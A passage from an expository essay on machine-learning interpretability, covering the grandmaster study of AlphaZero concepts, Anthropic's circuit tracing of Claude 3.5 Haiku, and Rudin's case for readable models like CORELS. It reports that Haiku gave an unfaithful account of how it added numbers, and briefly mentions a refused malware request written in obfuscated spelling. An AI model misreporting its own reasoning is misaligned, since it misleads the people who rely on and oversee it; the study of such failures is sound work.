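| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All the players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percent, which doesn't match the scores.) Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

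Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would make a chance result extremely unlikely. But their own counts show eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement probably still isn't due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported figure suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and want a larger one before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

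The researchers describe no control group, which is a more serious problem than the study's size and would remain in a larger study of the same design. By the third phase, each player had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which AlphaZero's answer was often a strange, quiet move. A player who had learned only to distrust the natural move would do better on the new puzzles without having learned any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that there was plenty of room to learn what sort of answer was wanted. When the student was a network, the researchers addressed part of this problem by comparing the results with training on random positions. They could have made a similar comparison here by showing some grandmasters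 AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

The paper does not name the players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess about the study's 2023 preprint, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored the 2022 paper with McGrath and analysed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one of the four already knew its style well.

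### A bishop that moves twice

In one of the published puzzles, White develops a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can attack it at once by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

The detour is meant to lure Black's pawn from h7 to h6, which matters four moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4, and Black moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to attack from a bishop. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six, with no immediate checkmate. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, and White has time to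 bring up more pieces. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

This is a good explanation of the move, and anyone with a chess program can check it by putting the pawn back. But people worked it out from AlphaZero's lines of play using ordinary chess analysis, and it doesn't use the list of weights that led the researchers to the position.

The list is supposed to represent what this puzzle has in common with others, which is hard to state precisely. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White plays a modest queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues write that the concept seems to use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They warn that this description may not be complete, and concede that it may not be clear what makes the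 examples one distinct concept. They also calculated how the concept relates to named ones and found links to "space" and "recapture", which would fit many chess positions.

The Lichess post offers a simpler account of why a grandmaster might miss the bishop move. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness, but they may not calculate far enough to see that the queen sacrifice works at the end of the line. The post also gives a more ordinary reason for luring the pawn forward, which is that it weakens Black's usual plan of advancing the f-pawn. If this is right, studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to calculate certain unpromising lines further, which is useful but not a new idea.

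### Whether the players understood something

The player who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Without a control group, other explanations for the improvement remain possible. If players really do learn such concepts from examples, they can act on something in AlphaZero that neither they nor the researchers can define.

There is a good case for calling that understanding. Chess coaches have long taught themes through sets of puzzles, and a student who finds the right move in a new position has learned the theme, even if she can't define it. Words might even get in the way, since a new concept has to be described in terms of old ones. The test is also stricter than asking whether people find an explanation convincing, because a player who is convinced but has learned nothing gets the next puzzle wrong, as players often did.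 The players also did more than guess moves. One explained in detail what the queen move in the second puzzle protects and prepares, while remarking that the pawn sacrifice it leads to was "not natural".

However, a score measures only whether a player's move matches AlphaZero's, and people can agree with a machine for reasons of their own, as doctors may have done with Watson for Oncology. Four examples also fit many different rules. If two grandmasters had studied the same concept, their answers on difficult new positions might have shown whether they had learned the same thing, but Schut and colleagues gave every player different concepts to test as many as possible.

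A player who has mastered the concept may still not know how AlphaZero chooses its moves. The weights in v separate the lines that the search preferred from those it rejected, but, as with a probe, a pattern that correlates with a choice may not have caused it. Unlike the algorithm recovered from the addition network, a concept from AlphaZero covers only one aspect of some positions, and Schut and colleagues note that a single plan may involve several concepts at once. At best, the players acquired a skill that they share with the machine. That skill would be valuable to someone who wants to play better chess, but it would not help a refused credit applicant, because she needs reasons she can state.

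### Repeating the study

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study, and outsiders can't repeat all of it. DeepMind has published the puzzles but has not released AlphaZero's code or games, and the researchers withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. Other researchers could apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. They could also teach each player half of a set of concepts and test everyone on all of them. If players improved as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned a general habit.

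The method might also work outside chess. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, relates it to work on language models in which researchers contrasted pairs of inputs and found directions that correlate with truth. The post cites an argument by Collin Burns, one of those researchers, that such methods should also work on systems more capable than people. But chess has an advantage that few other fields share, because AlphaZero's search ranks the lines of play before anyone looks for a concept, and the rules settle who has won. To learn from a medical model this way, a doctor would first need an equally reliable method of telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

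## Tracing single answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A concept extracted from AlphaZero may have had no influence on the move it seems to explain. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a more demanding attempt at explanation. They traced single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models, from prompt to output, and changed the intermediate steps to see whether the answer changed as expected.

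*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Like other language models, Haiku processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one token at a time. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its layers of hidden units, called neurons, process the information at each position. A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons harder to interpret individually.

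### Three concepts in two neurons

One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

For example, suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons. The neurons' activations define a point on a plane, with one giving the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Suppose also that training has placed the concepts in three directions on this plane, 120 degrees apart.

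| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. Neuron 1 reacts to all three subjects, and neuron 2 goes up for taxes and down for chess. But a later layer can recover each concept by measuring how far the point lies in that concept's direction. For taxes, it multiplies the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adds the results. This gives 1 for a text about taxes and −0.5 for the other two subjects. If the layer replaces negative totals with zero, its output is 1 for taxes and 0 for the other two.

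The arrangement works poorly when several concepts occur together. A text about both rivers and taxes puts the point at (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for rivers and taxes each respond at half strength. With all three subjects at once, the activations cancel out and no detector responds. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more directions than it has neurons, with little overlap between the directions, and any one passage of text involves only a tiny fraction of the concepts a model represents.

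### Training a sparse dictionary

To read such a network, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse dictionary does this by learning from a large collection of activations. If x is the list of activations at one moment, the dictionary tries to rebuild it as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength aᵢ that can't be negative. In its simplest form, training minimises

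L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features or using them strongly, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty makes the features readable. Without it, the dictionary for the two neurons could consist of the neurons themselves, with one entry for each neuron going up and one for it going down, which would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. With that dictionary, a text about taxes would require strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, while a single entry pointing in the taxes direction needs only a strength of 1. The penalty therefore makes training favour entries that match the concepts.

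It can also add features that the network doesn't use. If many of the texts concern both rivers and taxes, a fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild those activations with a strength of 1, while the separate entries need a total strength of 2. The dictionary would then gain a feature for "rivers and taxes". Ameisen and colleagues encountered a similar problem in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had learned many narrower features, and larger dictionaries split the concept even more finely.

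Their dictionary is of a special kind called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it learns to predict what each layer of neurons will output, given what went into it. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so that a single feature can replace a chain of near-identical ones. The loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

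where y is a layer's real output and ŷ is the prediction. The first sum runs over the layers, the second over all the features, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises at first and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one and the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the size of the feature's output weights, closes a loophole. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every output weight huge.

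The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. To name a feature, the researchers looked at passages that activate it and the output tokens it makes more likely.

### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues substitute the features for the neurons and call the result a replacement model. It is only a rough copy. On prompts that an 18-layer research model completed correctly but without great confidence, the best replacement chose the same next token half the time. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

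For a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy by adding the difference between the real activations and its predictions at each layer and position. Each of these differences is an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but this is not evidence for the explanation because the corrections guarantee it.

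With the attention patterns fixed, features affect each other in a simple way. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is its activation times a weight:

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

The sum of all the effects on t determines whether t becomes active. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a feature for Texas, 1.2 from a feature for capitals, −0.3 from elsewhere and 0.6 from an error node. A researcher can see that the Texas feature supplied more than half of the 3.5 total, and that 0.6 came from something unexplained. The network of all such effects, from the prompt's tokens to the output, is called an attribution graph.

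Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain, so they group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

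Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or similar sentences might have been so common in its training data that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. The other connects Dallas to Austin directly.

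After settling the feature labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. When they pushed the Dallas features below zero, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model no longer answered with a capital.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state features should not have changed the answer in this way. When the new place wasn't a US state, some substitutions worked only with stronger activations. These may be outside the model's normal range, so those results are weaker evidence.

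### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers could describe the addition features more exactly than any others because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph contains several parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size lead to one for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to one for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A path of intermediate precision also contributes.

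The feature for 6 and 9 amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such entries. Suppose a neuron activates when its inputs add up to a high enough total, and that this happens for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them must also be high enough to activate the neuron. No neuron can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step.

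Interventions mostly confirmed the paths. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but not the estimate of the size. The model then answered 98, as though both numbers had ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Most people would accept this explanation, since schools teach addition this way. But the graph for the longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. The self-report is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 using something like a memorised table. The part about the tens is unfaithful, as far as the method can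 detect. The error nodes could in principle hide a carrying step, but the interventions produced no evidence of one.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition and to add in separate ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add through backpropagation, which reinforces whatever computation produces right answers, so nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method.

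The same table entry, for 6 and 9, was also active in text with no obvious arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

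### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes. Even in these examples, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The fixed attention patterns are one of the main reasons the method fails. When the researchers asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, it correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, it said "B" because of a feature that is active on text following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the decisive step was in which parts of the text the attention layers attended to, and the graph treats those patterns as given. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find three features that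 seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these were crucial. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

Error nodes can limit tracing just as much. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in misspelled words with odd capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly like to understand unusual prompts like this, but the dictionary works worst on text unlike its training data.

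A dictionary may also predict activations well but use a different mechanism from the model's. The researchers tested this by making the same changes in the corrected copy and the original. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over further layers.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled the addition features from samples of text alone. For example, they took the table entry for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They discovered their mistakes only because arithmetic let them check every case. Researchers can't do this for features that represent something vaguer, such as the various grounds for refusing a request.

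Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, tested how far the most important nodes determine a model's output. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public version of the tracing tools, which Anthropic released two months after the papers (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). For each output, they took the three, five or ten nodes with the largest contributions, held them at a boosted activation, and altered the prompt, for instance by adding a neutral phrase at the start. The output stayed the same in only 31 to 50 percent of cases.

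Yu and colleagues' own method reached about 92 percent, and on one of the two tasks it needed an average of only 1.5 neurons. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method picks neurons for their ability to keep the output constant, and Yu and colleagues score it on the same ability. It also sets each neuron to 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and at that level a neuron may cause the model to output a word that the neuron normally has little effect on. The low figures for the graphs are still a warning that a diagram with a few boxes omits things the answer depends on.

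An experienced analyst with a good graph can find key steps within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours. Interventions take further time. Each graph explains only one token, and a 300-word reply contains around 400. At an hour per token, one person would need about ten working weeks to trace the whole reply.

### Plain neurons and automatic labels

Two developments in 2026 reduced the resources needed for tracing, and one suggests that researchers may not need a sparse dictionary at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of plain neurons perform as well as circuits made of sparse-dictionary features when both are equally sparse. It also reproduces findings from Anthropic's papers using plain neurons.

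Superposition would lead one to expect otherwise. In the example with rivers, taxes and chess, a text about taxes activates both neurons but only one dictionary feature, so a circuit of neurons ought to need more parts. Ameisen and colleagues had in fact compared the two, and their features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. The new result depends on a better way of choosing neurons, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, summarise. They score each neuron by

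α = m · ∂T/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation, T is the sum of the model's scores for its five likeliest next tokens, and ∂T/∂m is how fast T changes as m changes. They keep only the neurons that exceed a small fraction of T. Anthropic's comparison had simply dropped neurons with low activations, and a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. The two studies also used different dictionaries as the rival, since the newer one compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild one layer's activations, and not with cross-layer transcoders.

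Neurons need no dictionary training and leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. But they may be hard to label. The method also still takes the attention patterns as given, so it would be no better at explaining the model's answer to the question about the war.

The other development is automatic labelling. Arora and colleagues built a pipeline that groups neurons by which words in the prompt drive them and which output tokens they promote. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. On the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, automatic descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as human ones did, with average correlations of 0.77 for automatic and 0.78 for human descriptions. Automatic descriptions were better at predicting the group's effect on the output, with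 0.81 against 0.65 for human ones. People still had to choose the number of groups.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, a description of each feature in a graph and asked it to sort the features into groups. They tested this on graphs from Gemma-2-2B for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the others, the graph contained the relevant feature but GPT-5 mini missed it, and in the third the graph contained no such feature. The right answer became more likely when the group was strengthened and less likely when it was switched off.

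Labelling cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. At the higher price, labelling all 400 tokens of the reply above would cost $240 instead of taking ten weeks' work. It is less certain that the labels would be useful. The capitals task is among the best-understood examples in the field, and on arithmetic Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture the known structure. They also labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had a language model pick the most interesting ones. They then examined ten themselves, and two seemed worth reporting. In one, the words "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model was evidently predicting the North Fork of a river.

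### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

Features with sensible labels are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Some regions matched by chance because the analysis compared many of them without correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this experiment, collects similar results for neural networks. In one, Heap and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable, even though the networks had learned nothing.

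A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so a dictionary can find a feature that is active on the word "digital". That structure comes from the text and is preserved in the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a review was favourable. The network had not learned to judge films, but "awful" and "wonderful" presumably still produced different activations.

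The paper proposes analysing a randomised copy of each network in the same way and counting only what exceeds the copy's result. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. Comparison with a partly trained network can be a stricter test, since it shows whether a finding depends on the skill that researchers want to explain. Patel and colleagues instead compared their groups with random groupings of features from the same trained model, which scored far worse. This shows that their groups are coherent, but a randomised model might contain coherent groups too.

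Anthropic supports its best examples with interventions as well as labels. A random network can't name the capital of Texas, so there would be no answer for an intervention to change to "Sacramento". This defends that example well, but not interventions in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks. Such methods search for a set of components that fits an explanation, and a search with enough freedom usually finds one. Lindsey and colleagues limited that freedom by fixing their groups before measuring any effects. They kept some of it, however, because they typically tried interventions at a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

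### Whether a large model can be made readable

In April 2025, a month after the two papers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes, he wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own AI systems, and that they are right to be. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have argued against hoping to gain that understanding by taking models apart, on the grounds that complex systems are hard to compress into readable mechanisms.

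A language model probably wouldn't need billions of weights if a list of rules short enough to read could do the same work. Any readable account must therefore leave out most of the mechanism, and what it leaves out may matter on the next prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. They add that apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully.

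Anthropic's measurements also suggest that the problem grows with model size. The dictionary for Haiku had three times as many features as the largest one for the 18-layer research model, and it used 235 features per token, compared with 88. Its reconstruction error was still nearly twice as high, at 21.7 percent compared with 11.5 percent.

Amodei's side doesn't need to compress the whole model, however. A doctor can find a blocked artery without a complete account of the body, and a researcher can ask whether a model carried the one without understanding how it writes poetry. Tracing can also turn up things that nobody thought to ask about. Haiku had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". Before it had written a word of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the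 model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They then planted a chosen word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with it in 70 percent of cases. A model that produces one word at a time might have been expected to improvise its rhymes, and a researcher who only tested guesses made in advance could easily have missed the planning. (They found it in only about half of the poems they examined.)

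This work is also getting easier, and researchers may soon have much less of it to do themselves. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that propose a mechanism, design and run experiments, and check the results, while people set the aims. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the agents identified a single component of one attention layer that helps the model report what another person believes. Switching it off reduced accuracy on such questions from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71 percent. This is useful progress on attention, where the graphs are weakest, but it is far from a complete mechanism, because knowing which part a model needs for a task doesn't explain how that part works.

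The disagreement is sharpest over what one can conclude when tracing finds nothing. If a graph shows that a model made up its explanation of how it did a sum, and interventions support this, the finding stands even though most of the model remains unexamined. A claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is different, because it also covers everything the graphs leave out. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their present methods found no problems, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed them.

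## Models built to be readable

Developers can restrict a model before training so that people can read the result directly, rather than having to trace whatever structure training produced. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment call for such models, because explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are unreliable.

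### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

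A model built to imitate another can also match its outputs while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that used only those two could have produced the same pattern. The vendor keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't read it to check whether it uses race.

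This argument doesn't rule out every kind of explanation, because a statement about one decision can be true without reproducing the whole model. A lender can check a counterfactual, for example, by running the model again. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that the smallest change varies from person to person and may depend on circumstances that aren't in the lender's database.

### Three rules against 130 questions

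Rudin's case rests on there being readable models that are just as accurate. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, looked for one that could match COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their method, CORELS, learned this list:

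1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

A hypothetical male defendant aged 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the model predicts a new charge. If he were 23 with the same record, none of the first three rules would apply, and the model would predict no new charge. His lawyer can see that being a year older would have changed the prediction, and can ask a judge whether that is sensible. She can also see that the model predicts a new charge for a man of 19 with no record, based only on his age and sex.

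People wrote the conditions, such as "aged 21 or 22", and the computer chose and ordered them. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest cost, where

cost = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the training records, or about 31 people. There were about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives nearly 1.8 million possible lists of three rules, and far more longer ones. The program avoids trying them all by discarding unfinished lists. Suppose the best list so far has an error rate plus rule penalty of 0.345, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34 percent of the people in the training records. That list's total will be at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35, because later rules can't change earlier predictions, so the program can skip every list that begins with those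 two rules. When nothing is left to search, it has proved that no better list exists for those conditions and records. Rudin reports that this took under a minute for the Florida data.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues learned a list from nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Neither was much better than predicting "no" for everybody, which would have been right 54 percent of the time because 46 percent of the people did face a new charge.

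The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence against opaque learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin herself says that people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison is a better argument against secrecy and against a questionnaire with more than 130 items. (If clerks mistype one item in a hundred, about 73 percent of such questionnaires will contain an error.) Stronger evidence against opaque learned models comes from Angelino and colleagues, who also tried random forests, support vector machines and other standard methods on the same records and found no significant difference in accuracy.

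The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS, and both wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. CORELS never included a condition about race in its rules, even when the researchers made such conditions available, but the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer criminal records. Anyone who reads the rules can see how age and criminal record lead to the difference in errors, and can argue about whether a court should accept it.

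### Many good models, and one that people can read

It may seem lucky that such a short list did as well as everything else. Rudin thinks it is common, and her reason involves what statisticians call the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it, the set contains every model f whose error comes close enough to that of the best model f*:

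error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

where ε is the difference that the user is willing to ignore. If many different models qualify, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

Noise in the data makes the set larger, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Whether someone faces a new charge depends on many things that no court file records, so even the best model will often be wrong, and many others will be wrong about equally often. Each test group in the Florida study had 692 people, so chance alone would make a measured accuracy of 66.5 percent vary by about 1.8 percentage points. The half-point gap between the rule lists and COMPAS amounts to three or four people.

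*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves, under certain assumptions, that a large Rashomon set must contain simpler models. Those assumptions may not hold for a given problem, and nobody can check by listing all the good models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several very different learning methods on the data instead. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large. The Florida records pass this check, as did the data in a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and that one won a prize. If the credit agency in Vienna had used such a model, the applicant might not have needed an expert to work out what the agency owed her.

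A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for the person being judged, because equally good models can make different predictions about her. In three of the ten rounds in Florida, CORELS learned an additional rule that predicts a new charge for anyone aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a man of 24 with two offences therefore depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had held back. When they restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced an even shorter list with similar accuracy, and this one gives the 19-year-old with no record a favourable prediction. He could see from either list exactly how the court's software had assessed him, but not why the court had chosen that list.

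Rudin proposes that regulators bar companies from selling an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies selling opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even that would force them to try building a readable model, which Rudin suspects many never do. She expects resistance, because it is hard to charge for each prediction once customers can work out the answer from three lines of text.

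### Where the variables run out

Unlike age or prior offences, a single pixel means nothing to people before training begins. A rule about its brightness is useless for recognising birds, because the bird may be anywhere in the picture. Rudin concedes that short rules over pixels make no sense, and for images she describes another design, the prototype network. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

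People can read the final step, as they can with Watson's weighted sum of evidence, but not the learned layers that measure similarity. If the network scored a throat as similar because of the lighting, the user would see only a high score next to two pictures of throats.

Language is harder still, because to continue a sentence or a computer program, a model has to work out things that no column in a table contains, such as what a pronoun refers to or how many brackets are still open. Finding such variables is most of what the model learns, so a designer can't simply supply them. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, but she had worked on healthcare, criminal justice, electricity grids and finance, so her evidence doesn't show that anyone could build a readable model that writes.

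### A language model with most of its connections cut

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a restriction that doesn't require naming variables in advance. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so the restriction discourages superposition.

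Training proceeds almost as usual, but after each correction of the weights, the program keeps only those furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it kept two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the last two would become zero. They would still receive corrections in the next round, so a lost connection can return if its weight grows large enough. The program starts by keeping all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains.

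One of the resulting circuits closes quotation marks. Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. Two neurons in an early layer of the model respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either type of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

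Gao and colleagues measured a model's readability by the number of edges in its circuits, averaged over 20 small tasks they had written. Each task had two possible completions. For each one, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86 percent. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

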